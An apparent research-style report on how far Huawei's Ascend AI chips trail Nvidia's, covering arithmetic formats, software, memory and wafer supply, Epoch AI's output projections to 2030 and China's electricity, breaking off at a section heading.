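How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's depends on the measure. In 4-bit arithmetic, Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) and Nvidia's B300 does 13.5, nearly seven times as many. 4-bit arithmetic stores each number in only four bits, which makes the numbers less precise but quicker to process, so a finished model is cheaper to run.

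The choice of number format explains much of the disagreement about the size of the gap. Blablová and Rahman found only a threefold difference in 2025 because they compared the 910C with Nvidia's B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. The B300 is more than five times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so 16-bit comparisons leave out much of Nvidia's recent progress.

Comparing chips in different number formats can also overstate Huawei's performance. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The 950PR does about as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 does 8-bit ones, which could explain the higher rating. Developers who can use 4-bit numbers do benefit, because the H100 has no 4-bit hardware, but Nvidia's current chips have it and are much faster.

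Although the 950 replaces the 910C, it does fewer calculations per second. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to get more working dies from each wafer, because SMIC now has to make most of the dies, whereas TSMC made many of those for the 910C. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910C's dies. If either is right, the 950 is the first fair test of Chinese factories, and the 910C is a poor guide to what they could do in 2025.

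The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second in and out of memory, half as much as the B300 and more than the H100. AI models answer a prompt in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed determines how long this takes. In the second, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, and its speed depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic.

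Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 around this division. The 950PR is for prefill and has slower memory, which moves only 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT is for decode and training, and uses the scarce HBM. A data centre can use both to answer the same question, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

Together, all 1.5 million Ascends have about as much bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's bandwidth figures, which cover only the Ascends with Chinese HBM, imply that Nvidia's 2026 output will equal about 21 million H100s. Measured by bandwidth, Nvidia leads by roughly 18 to 1 instead of 26 to 1.

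Price comparisons are less certain because Huawei does not publish a price. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei, but the same memory bandwidth from either.

Huawei's expected revenue suggests that its average chip is much cheaper than this. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. The 950PR must cost less than the 950DT, and some of the year's chips may not sell until 2027, but this may not explain the whole difference. Huawei may also plan to ship fewer than 1.5 million. If a 950PR costs about $8,000, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar falls from 3.4 times to about 1.4 times. However, a Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 for use in China,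 so it must choose among Huawei's chips, other Chinese chips and whatever Nvidia chips the two governments allow.

### Software decides how much of the speed is usable

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that Nvidia has been improving for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than ten years younger. CANN has to divide each calculation among thousands of small processing units and keep them all supplied with data. When it does this badly, units sit idle and the chip runs slower than its rated speed.

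DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, roughly a fifth less than the 76% its specifications would suggest. This was one laboratory's test of one chip, but DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at getting the most out of hardware, so other companies probably got less performance from the chip.

In 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that developers found CANN poorly documented and prone to frequent crashes. Huawei sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to rewrite their CUDA programs. Many Chinese companies ran finished models on Ascends and kept their limited supply of Nvidia chips for training.

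Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. When a company runs a finished model, separate groups of chips answer different users, so a crash does much less damage. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Huawei had trained some models on its Ascend chips by 2025, but the runs it disclosed used only several thousand chips.

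DeepSeek gave up training its R2 model on Ascends, but in April 2026 it released V4, which it had optimised for Ascend and CANN. Huawei's engineers worked on V4 before the launch, and DeepSeek did not give Nvidia or AMD the same early access, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 to customers within hours, and the demand that followed reportedly raised the price of the 950PR by about 20%.

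This is real progress for CANN, but V4 is evidence only that Ascends can run a leading model, not that they can train one. Huawei said in September 2026 that tests of the 950DT, its training chip, had produced "good results" and that it expected many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. If a leading laboratory completed a very large training run on 950DTs, that would be stronger evidence than any benchmark.

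Huawei is trying to make CANN easier to adopt. The 950 has extra circuitry to support the style of programming that CUDA uses, even though this circuitry takes up space on a die that Huawei was trying to shrink. Huawei (2026) also says that CANN works with PyTorch and vLLM, which AI developers use widely, and that the company has released all of CANN as open-source software. Outside developers can now find and fix faults themselves instead of waiting for Huawei's engineers.

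### What joining weak chips can recover

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting far more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables and delivers about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 160 for a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s. Huawei gets nearly twice the performance, but it uses more than five times as many chips and much more electricity.

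Unlike its successor, the CloudMatrix lets any of its chips send data to any other at full speed, although that speed, 400 gigabytes a second, is less than half that of Nvidia's rack. A model too large for a few chips can therefore run across all 384 with little congestion.

The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD has a more complicated structure. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, and connects eight pods through another layer of switches. Huawei rates each chip's connection at about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, slightly faster than in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but this rating only measures how fast a chip can send data into the shared network.

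Huawei had not shown the full system by the summer of 2026. The machine it displayed in July had 1,024 chips, as many as a single pod in the larger design, so it did not test the hardest part, which is joining the pods. Huawei says Atlas 950 systems are already in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware could not tell how large those systems are.

Even a full SuperPoD has less computing power than its number of chips suggests. It can perform 16,000 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, about as much as 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. It would also use many of Huawei's best chips. If Huawei makes 320,000 950DTs in 2026, they will fill 39 SuperPoDs, with none left for smaller systems. McGuire calculates that by 2027 Huawei could make about 600 SuperPoDs under his aggressive assumptions, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

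Connecting more Ascend chips can therefore make it possible to run a model that is too large for a few chips, or to run it fast enough. In practice, the connected chips lose some of their total computing power because they wait for data and large systems break down more often.

Reports of how many systems Huawei has installed should also be read with care. In September 2025, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 supernodes, the predecessors of the Atlas 950. A year later, Huawei announced more than 1,000 deployments. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reported that these were Ascend 950 systems, while *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (City News Service, 2026) reported that they used the older 910C.

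City News Service is almost certainly right. A thousand systems of 384 chips would need 384,000 910Cs, which Huawei could have made. A thousand Atlas 950s would need more than a million chips, even if each system were only as large as the one Huawei displayed in July. That is about as many 950 chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

Huawei's next design, the Atlas 960E, joins 4,096 chips, half as many as the full Atlas 950, for the same total speed, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei'nin hedefinde Nvidia'nın çip imparatorluğu var*. Huawei claims it will train a model with 10 trillion parameters up to 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950. It also says its new optical parts will let 5,500 units replace 48,000 modules in a 960 system, which would double the time between failures, as 董 reports. If this works, it will reduce failures, one of the main problems with connecting so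 many chips. But these are Huawei's own claims, and customers can't buy the system until the second half of 2027.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2026, after Epoch AI had built its model, Huawei brought its next chips forward. Its rotating chairman, David Wang, said that the Ascend 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports. Huawei had previously promised the 960 series for the fourth quarter of 2027. It also doubled the planned 4-bit speed of the 960PR. Tom's Hardware gives these specifications:

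| Chip | Planned launch | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

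The new dates make part of Epoch AI's forecast too pessimistic about Huawei. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 petaflops for a Rubin chip in training and 2 for Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on time, with 4 petaflops, the lead will be about nine times. The 960PR is for running models. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaflops for that task, which would make its lead about six times.

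Nvidia's lead today is about sevenfold, so Huawei's faster schedule would roughly stop the gap from widening in 2027 but not close it. In 4-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 970, due in 2028, should about match the B300, which Nvidia released in 2025. That would still leave Huawei three years behind, at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years.

Huawei could launch the 960DT in early 2027 but make very few of them until much later that year. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same manufacturing process as the 950, so Huawei will probably have to put more silicon in each package to double the speed, and each chip will then use more of SMIC's capacity.

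The 960DT also needs a lot of memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950DTs made in 2026 will have only 96 gigabytes each, less than the version in the table, so that Huawei can make more chips with the HBM it has. The 960DT has three times as much memory as those 950DTs but only twice the 8-bit speed. With a fixed supply of HBM, Huawei would therefore get about a third less total 8-bit computing power by making 960DTs instead, unless it also sells a 960DT with less memory.

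## Why output cannot rise faster: memory, wafers and yield

Huawei can't make AI chips as fast as customers order them. Companies that ordered the Ascend 950DT in late 2026 will wait until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Some of these companies turned to Ascend because of the new American restrictions in November, so the queue reflects a jump in demand as well as slow production. Most analysts blame the slow production on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they disagree about whether SMIC also makes too few logic dies.

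### Why HBM is hard to make

To make HBM, a factory etches vertical holes through each wafer of memory dies, fills the holes with copper, and grinds the wafer down to about a twentieth of a millimetre. It then stacks eight or more dies so that the copper connections line up. Dies can crack or bend during stacking, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack.

The SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly. At those rates, only about a quarter of the dies end up in usable stacks (0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25). If every layer carries the same risk, a process that completes 70% of its eight-layer stacks will complete only 59% of twelve-layer ones.

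Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites unnamed sources who put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the next type, at a similar 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at 2026 prices those bits are more profitable. Its stock-market prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to make much more HBM, because they think the government will insist on it.

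Export controls slow CXMT but don't stop it. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy Japanese machines for making the vertical holes.

### A stockpile that runs out in 2026

Huawei has so far avoided most of these problems by using foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought before the controls took effect, according to SemiAnalysis. Because BIS announced the controls on 2 December 2024 but did not fully enforce them until 31 December, Samsung could ship 7 million of those stacks, more than half of the total stockpile, in the four weeks between.

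Each Ascend 910C uses eight of these stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none failed. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and predicted that Huawei would then make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026.

Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to IDC, instead of falling as predicted. The stockpile lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected, and Huawei also found a way to build a chip without HBM.

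Epoch AI infers that this chip, the 950PR, uses something close to LPDDR, the cheap memory found in phones, because the chip moves data only half as fast as the 910C. A purported photograph of the chip also shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory HBM, but Epoch AI's reading seems more likely. The 750,000 chips need about 96 million gigabytes of memory, and if it were HBM, some Chinese factory would be making huge quantities of it without anyone having noticed.

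DeepSeek's V4 has driven up demand for Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory as a substitute for HBM. This suggests that slower memory is more useful than SemiAnalysis thought when it dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei still needs HBM for training and for generating text.

Smugglers supply some HBM too. SemiAnalysis exposed the distributors involved in one large route and, in September 2025, believed that the route had closed. Wang and colleagues think that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3, partly through foreign offices and partners in third countries. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters. It had also reported in September 2026 that Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

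Huawei may be counting on foreign memory for its next chip as well. According to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026), Huawei has reportedly told some customers that a considerable share of the HBM in the 960DT will come from Samsung and SK Hynix. The old stockpile is mostly a slower type that would not suit this chip, so Huawei would need newer memory that the controls forbid. Every 100,000 960DTs would use 29 million gigabytes of HBM, more than all the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expected Huawei to use in 2026. The report is second-hand, but if it is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese factories to meet its needs in early 2027.

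### CXMT is only beginning to make HBM

Epoch AI's projections depend on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Epoch AI takes the wafer forecasts from SemiAnalysis and adds its own assumptions about Huawei's share of the memory.

| End of year | CXMT's memory wafers per month | Of which for HBM | Huawei's assumed share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
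| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 65% |

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches a rate of 30,000 HBM wafers a month only in December 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Its estimate of CXMT's usable supply for 2026 is therefore three-quarters lower than the 360,000 wafers that a full year at that rate would give. That supply, with a little from the smaller maker XMC, is enough for the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

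Even that number may be too high. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun to make HBM3E in small quantities. In October, a source told Reuters that limited production would begin within two months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line is producing anything.

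Each 950DT has four stacks of HBM, so 240,000 chips contain nearly a million stacks. Making that many would surely count as volume production. Yet Huawei put the 950DT into service on its own cloud in August 2026 and does not name the company that makes the memory.

CXMT might be selling Huawei the older HBM3. It has already sent samples of HBM3, and the reports about HBM3E don't cover it. The memory might instead be foreign, or Huawei may have made far fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected. Low output would fit both the year-long queue and the news that Huawei was still testing its 950DT training systems in December. It seems the most likely explanation, though the chips Huawei did make may contain some foreign memory.

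Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total computing power for 2026 would be only about 14% lower. A one-year delay in CXMT's expansion would matter more in 2028, when Huawei would get roughly half the computing power from Chinese HBM that Epoch AI projects.

The wafer forecasts could still prove right. They count wafers that enter CXMT's factories at the end of December 2026, and those will not become finished chips until about May 2027. CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, and hopes to complete it by the end of 2026.

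Huawei has designed its own HBM, with twice as many data connections as the HBM4 standard. More connections allow slower memory to deliver the same bandwidth, which would help a manufacturer that can't make the fastest dies. The design bonds whole wafers in five layers instead of stacking individual dies. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, warns that this could reduce yield. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies, so if 80% of the dies on each of five wafers worked, only about a third of the stacks would work. Huawei has not disclosed a manufacturer or a yield.

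### Making logic dies without EUV

Huawei stockpiled logic dies as well as memory. In 2024 it used a shell company to obtain more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in breach of American export controls. Each 910C chip needs two, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use them up by about mid-2026 and then depend on SMIC.

SMIC makes the 950PR with a process called N+3, which fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030, because SMIC can't buy EUV machines and China probably won't have its own before then.

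SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that processing a wafer for the 910C takes six months and packaging the chip takes two more, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC needs about three months for a comparable wafer and one or two for advanced packaging. The extra passes through SMIC's DUV machines explain part of the difference. But TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines, so SMIC probably also has too few machines or uses them less efficiently.

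A long production cycle delays every expansion, though it doesn't by itself reduce the number of chips a factory finishes each month. If a company doubles its output every year, getting its chips three or four months later reduces each year's total by nearly a fifth.

Yield is a bigger problem, especially for large dies. The yield formula gives the defect density in Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield:

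0.70 = e^(−D × 137), so D ≈ 0.0026 defects per mm²

Huawei's own dies fall between the phone chip and the 800 mm² die in that example:

| Die | Area | Yield at this defect density |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% |

SMIC does not publish its yields, so these percentages are only an illustration. If they are right, Huawei's smaller 950 die is twice as likely to work as a 910C die, and the smaller size also lets more dies fit on a wafer.

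TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would be unsuitable for data-centre chips because yields on large dies would be too low. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei has taken roughly this approach with the 950, so the more optimistic analysis is the better guide.

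### Whether wafers still limit output

SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that SMIC had more than enough capacity for Huawei. It estimated SMIC's output of wafers at 7 nm or better at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. It thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all those wafers.

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000 a month, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025.

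A rough calculation shows how much yield matters. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a standard wafer. If 35% of them work, a wafer provides enough working dies for 24 Ascend 950s, of which perhaps a fifth will fail in packaging. To make the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month. If only 10% of the dies worked, it would need 16,000.

| Share of SMIC's advanced wafers that Huawei needs | SMIC makes 60,000 a month | SMIC makes 20,000 a month |
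|---|---|---|
| 35% of dies work | 8% | 23% |
| 10% of dies work | 27% | 80% |

SemiAnalysis is clearly right if the higher figures for SMIC's capacity and yield are both correct. In the worst case, Huawei would need most of SMIC's advanced wafers, which are also needed for phone chips and by other AI companies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this wafer shortage a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips.

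JP Morgan is also more cautious than SemiAnalysis. According to 3DTested, it forecast in 2025 that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² for Huawei in 2026. By area, that is enough silicon for about 720,000 Ascend 950s. The 950's smaller dies have better yields, so the same wafers could probably provide more than a million of the chips. JP Morgan was also forecasting actual production, which depends on memory supply because SMIC has no reason to make dies for chips that Huawei can't finish. SemiAnalysis was describing what the factories could make if memory were plentiful.

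SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. By the third quarter it was using 97.3%, as The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports. But these percentages cover all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chips for products such as cars and household electronics.

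SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. According to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, he added that AI memory might then be roughly in balance while computing chips stayed scarce. He was talking about chipmaking in general, and SMIC, which is raising its prices, benefits from talk of shortages. But Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to ease first.

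These limits seem to hurt Huawei's smaller rivals more. Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but Tom's Hardware, which published the article, warned that low yields at SMIC and scarce HBM could prevent this. TrendForce also said that SMIC's limited capacity could slow Cambricon's growth. IDC's figures suggest that Cambricon shipped only about 100,000 chips in the first half of the year.

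SemiAnalysis was too quick to declare the wafer problem solved, and Huawei's 950PR is the best evidence that wafers still matter. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026, which Tom's Hardware expects to fall short of demand. The chip doesn't appear to need HBM, so an HBM shortage can't explain why Huawei doesn't make more. The ordinary memory it uses is also in short supply worldwide, but SMIC's capacity and slow production are at least as plausible a cause. HBM probably limits output of the 950DT, while wafers may limit output of the 950PR and some smaller companies' chips.

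Huawei is building its own factories, which could eventually exceed SMIC's current output of comparable chips. They would increase its supply of logic dies but not of HBM.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI has worked out how much computing power Huawei could produce under three sets of assumptions:

| Scenario | Year | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
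| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | About 1 million | About 1% |
| The same, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | About 11 million | About 11% |
| Optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The scenario with only Chinese HBM uses the CXMT forecasts above and assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. In this scenario, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. Under these assumptions, Huawei's output stays at or below about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

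This scenario leaves out the 950PR and other chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep making such chips. But Huawei has since announced a 960PR with only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so it may well keep making chips with slower memory. A million 960PRs would add about a million H100-equivalents and double Epoch AI's projection for 2028, but Huawei would still produce only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia.

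Epoch AI doesn't expect this extreme smuggling scenario to happen, but includes it to show that even successful smuggling couldn't close the gap. Even at the very low price of $15 a gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Companies could hardly hide trade on that scale, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have to divert the memory from customers who already want more than the three companies can make.

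In the 2030 scenario, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. The 2 million total is also well above the published forecast, relayed by TweakTown, of 1.41 million a month by 2030.

Forecasts of Chinese memory capacity have been too low before. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* adds that Beijing is pressing CXMT to share its technology with smaller memory makers. So 2 million looks ambitious but not absurd, though wafers of ordinary memory are much easier to make than wafers of HBM.

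The 2030 estimate also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI assumed it would do 16 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, or about 8 in 8-bit. Huawei's preliminary figure is now 7.2 in 8-bit, which would lower the estimate to about 11–16 million. Making that many would take a lot of logic as well as memory, since a 980 is meant to be seven times as fast as a 950 and SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If SMIC or the packaging companies can't keep up, Epoch AI's figures are upper bounds.

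### From too little memory to weak chips

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM into two parts. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the other is how much more arithmetic Nvidia gets out of each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks rapidly as CXMT expands and improves its yields, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory more than triples. By 2028, doubling Huawei's HBM supply would still double its output, but each extra gigabyte would add only a ninth as much computing power for Huawei as for Nvidia.

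Part of this shift comes from Huawei's choice to give the 960DT so much memory for its speed. If Huawei put half as much memory in each chip, it could make twice as many chips with the same HBM, and Nvidia's total lead in 2028 would fall from about 100-fold to about 50-fold. But Huawei would need twice as many logic dies, and large models would have to be spread over more chips.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output by this measure to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

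Huawei can do little to increase its chips' arithmetic speed with SMIC's current technology. It can make the dies larger, which lowers their yield, or put more dies in each package, which makes every failed package more expensive. Nvidia is also using bigger packages, with denser dies.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, a technique that splits a circuit between two logic dies and stacks one on top of the other. This fits twice as many transistors into the same footprint without shrinking them. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

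The connections between the layers have to be extremely dense. The solder bumps in an ordinary HBM stack are too big, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads directly together. China starts from a good position because its packaging companies are experienced, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and export controls don't cover most of the machines for stacking two layers. The controls do cover some of the machines needed to stack three or more.

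Huawei is using phone chips to learn the technique. The folded Kirin 9050 is already in its Mate 90 Pro Max phone, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, an article on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức. Huawei says folding increased the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. It also claims a 41% cut in power and a 13% increase in peak clock speed, but these come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

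An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. With the same defect density as before, about half of all stacks made from two 137 mm² phone dies would work (0.70 × 0.70), compared with about 12% for two 400 mm² dies, the size in the Ascend 950, and less than 2% for two 800 mm² dies. Bonding failures would lower all of these yields. Cooling is also harder because an Ascend gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

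For these reasons, Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. By then it will have had several years of practice on phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions and have dies that are cheap to discard.

Nvidia will probably stack logic before Huawei does. It is expected to do so in its Feynman chip in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for that year's unfolded Ascend. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Its roadmap for phone chips shows density rising by about 5% a year until 2030 and then by more than a third in 2031. Two layers would barely be enough to reach the densities planned through 2030, so the 2031 increase probably depends on a third layer or on much better circuit design.

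### What would prove the projections wrong

At the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei would produce a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 using Chinese HBM. A higher share would show that Epoch AI had seriously underestimated CXMT, SMIC or both. A simpler test will come well before then, because anyone who takes apart Huawei's 950DT or 960DT chips should be able to see who made the memory. If CXMT made it, Chinese production is further along than the reports suggest. If Samsung or SK Hynix did, Epoch AI may be right about Chinese factories but have underestimated smuggling.

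CXMT's yield is the most useful number to watch in 2027. An increase from 25% to 50% would double its HBM output without using more wafers. If the yield stays near 25%, or if CXMT uses its wafers for ordinary memory, which is more profitable, even the projected 1% may be too high.

The forecast that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind could prove wrong if China obtained EUV machines or Huawei folded an Ascend before 2030. One possible sign of preparation for folding is that Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid-bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half. Global Times reports that a Shanghai company has shown a new lithography machine that it says rivals foreign ones. But it is a "dry" machine, which can't print patterns as fine as the immersion DUV machines that SMIC already uses for its 7 nm chips.

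Nvidia could also do worse than Epoch AI expects. Reports suggest that it may cut the memory in its Rubin Ultra chip to as little as 192 gigabytes, and that the densest systems built around the chip have been delayed to 2028. A one-year delay would narrow the gap, but the lead is a hundredfold, so only a far bigger failure would make the race close.

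## Whether China has the electricity, and whether it can make up for weaker chips

Plentiful electricity could help China in two ways, though it can't fix Huawei's shortage of memory and working dies. China could run many weak chips in place of a few strong ones, and it could switch on new chips quickly while American companies wait for a grid connection.

### The power that chip factories use

Chip factories use very little of China's electricity, even though they run day and night. All of the country's high-tech and equipment manufacturing, which covers far more than chips, used 600.8 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026).

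China has enough electricity to make its chips, even on a rough, high estimate of what the factories use. SMIC may process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and CXMT may reach 350,000 memory wafers a month by the end of the year. Together that is about 4.9 million wafers a year, most of them for products other than AI chips. At 5,000 kWh per wafer, which is probably well above the true figure, the factories would use about 25 billion kWh a year, or roughly 0.2% of what China generates. More electricity would not replace the lithography machines they can't buy.

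### How much electricity China has

China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. It also added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that year, up from 429 GW in 2024. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026) reports that China has added more capacity since 2021 than the United States has in its whole history.

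These capacity figures make the growth look bigger than it is, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Consumption is a better guide. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026), a cover story in the business magazine Caixin, describes how China is moving data centres to the desert and pairing them with green energy. It puts China's total electricity consumption at just over 10 trillion kWh in 2025, growing by about 5%, or 500 billion kWh, a year. One gigawatt running all year provides 8.76 billion kWh, so that growth equals about 57 GW running without a break.

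China's government plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity from 2026 to 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That would mean building much more slowly than in 2025, so China will probably exceed the plan. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 3,400 GW over roughly the same period, almost six times the American figure. Goldman Sachs expects that by 2030 China will have spare capacity equal to more than three times the world's data-centre demand.

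### How much its data centres use

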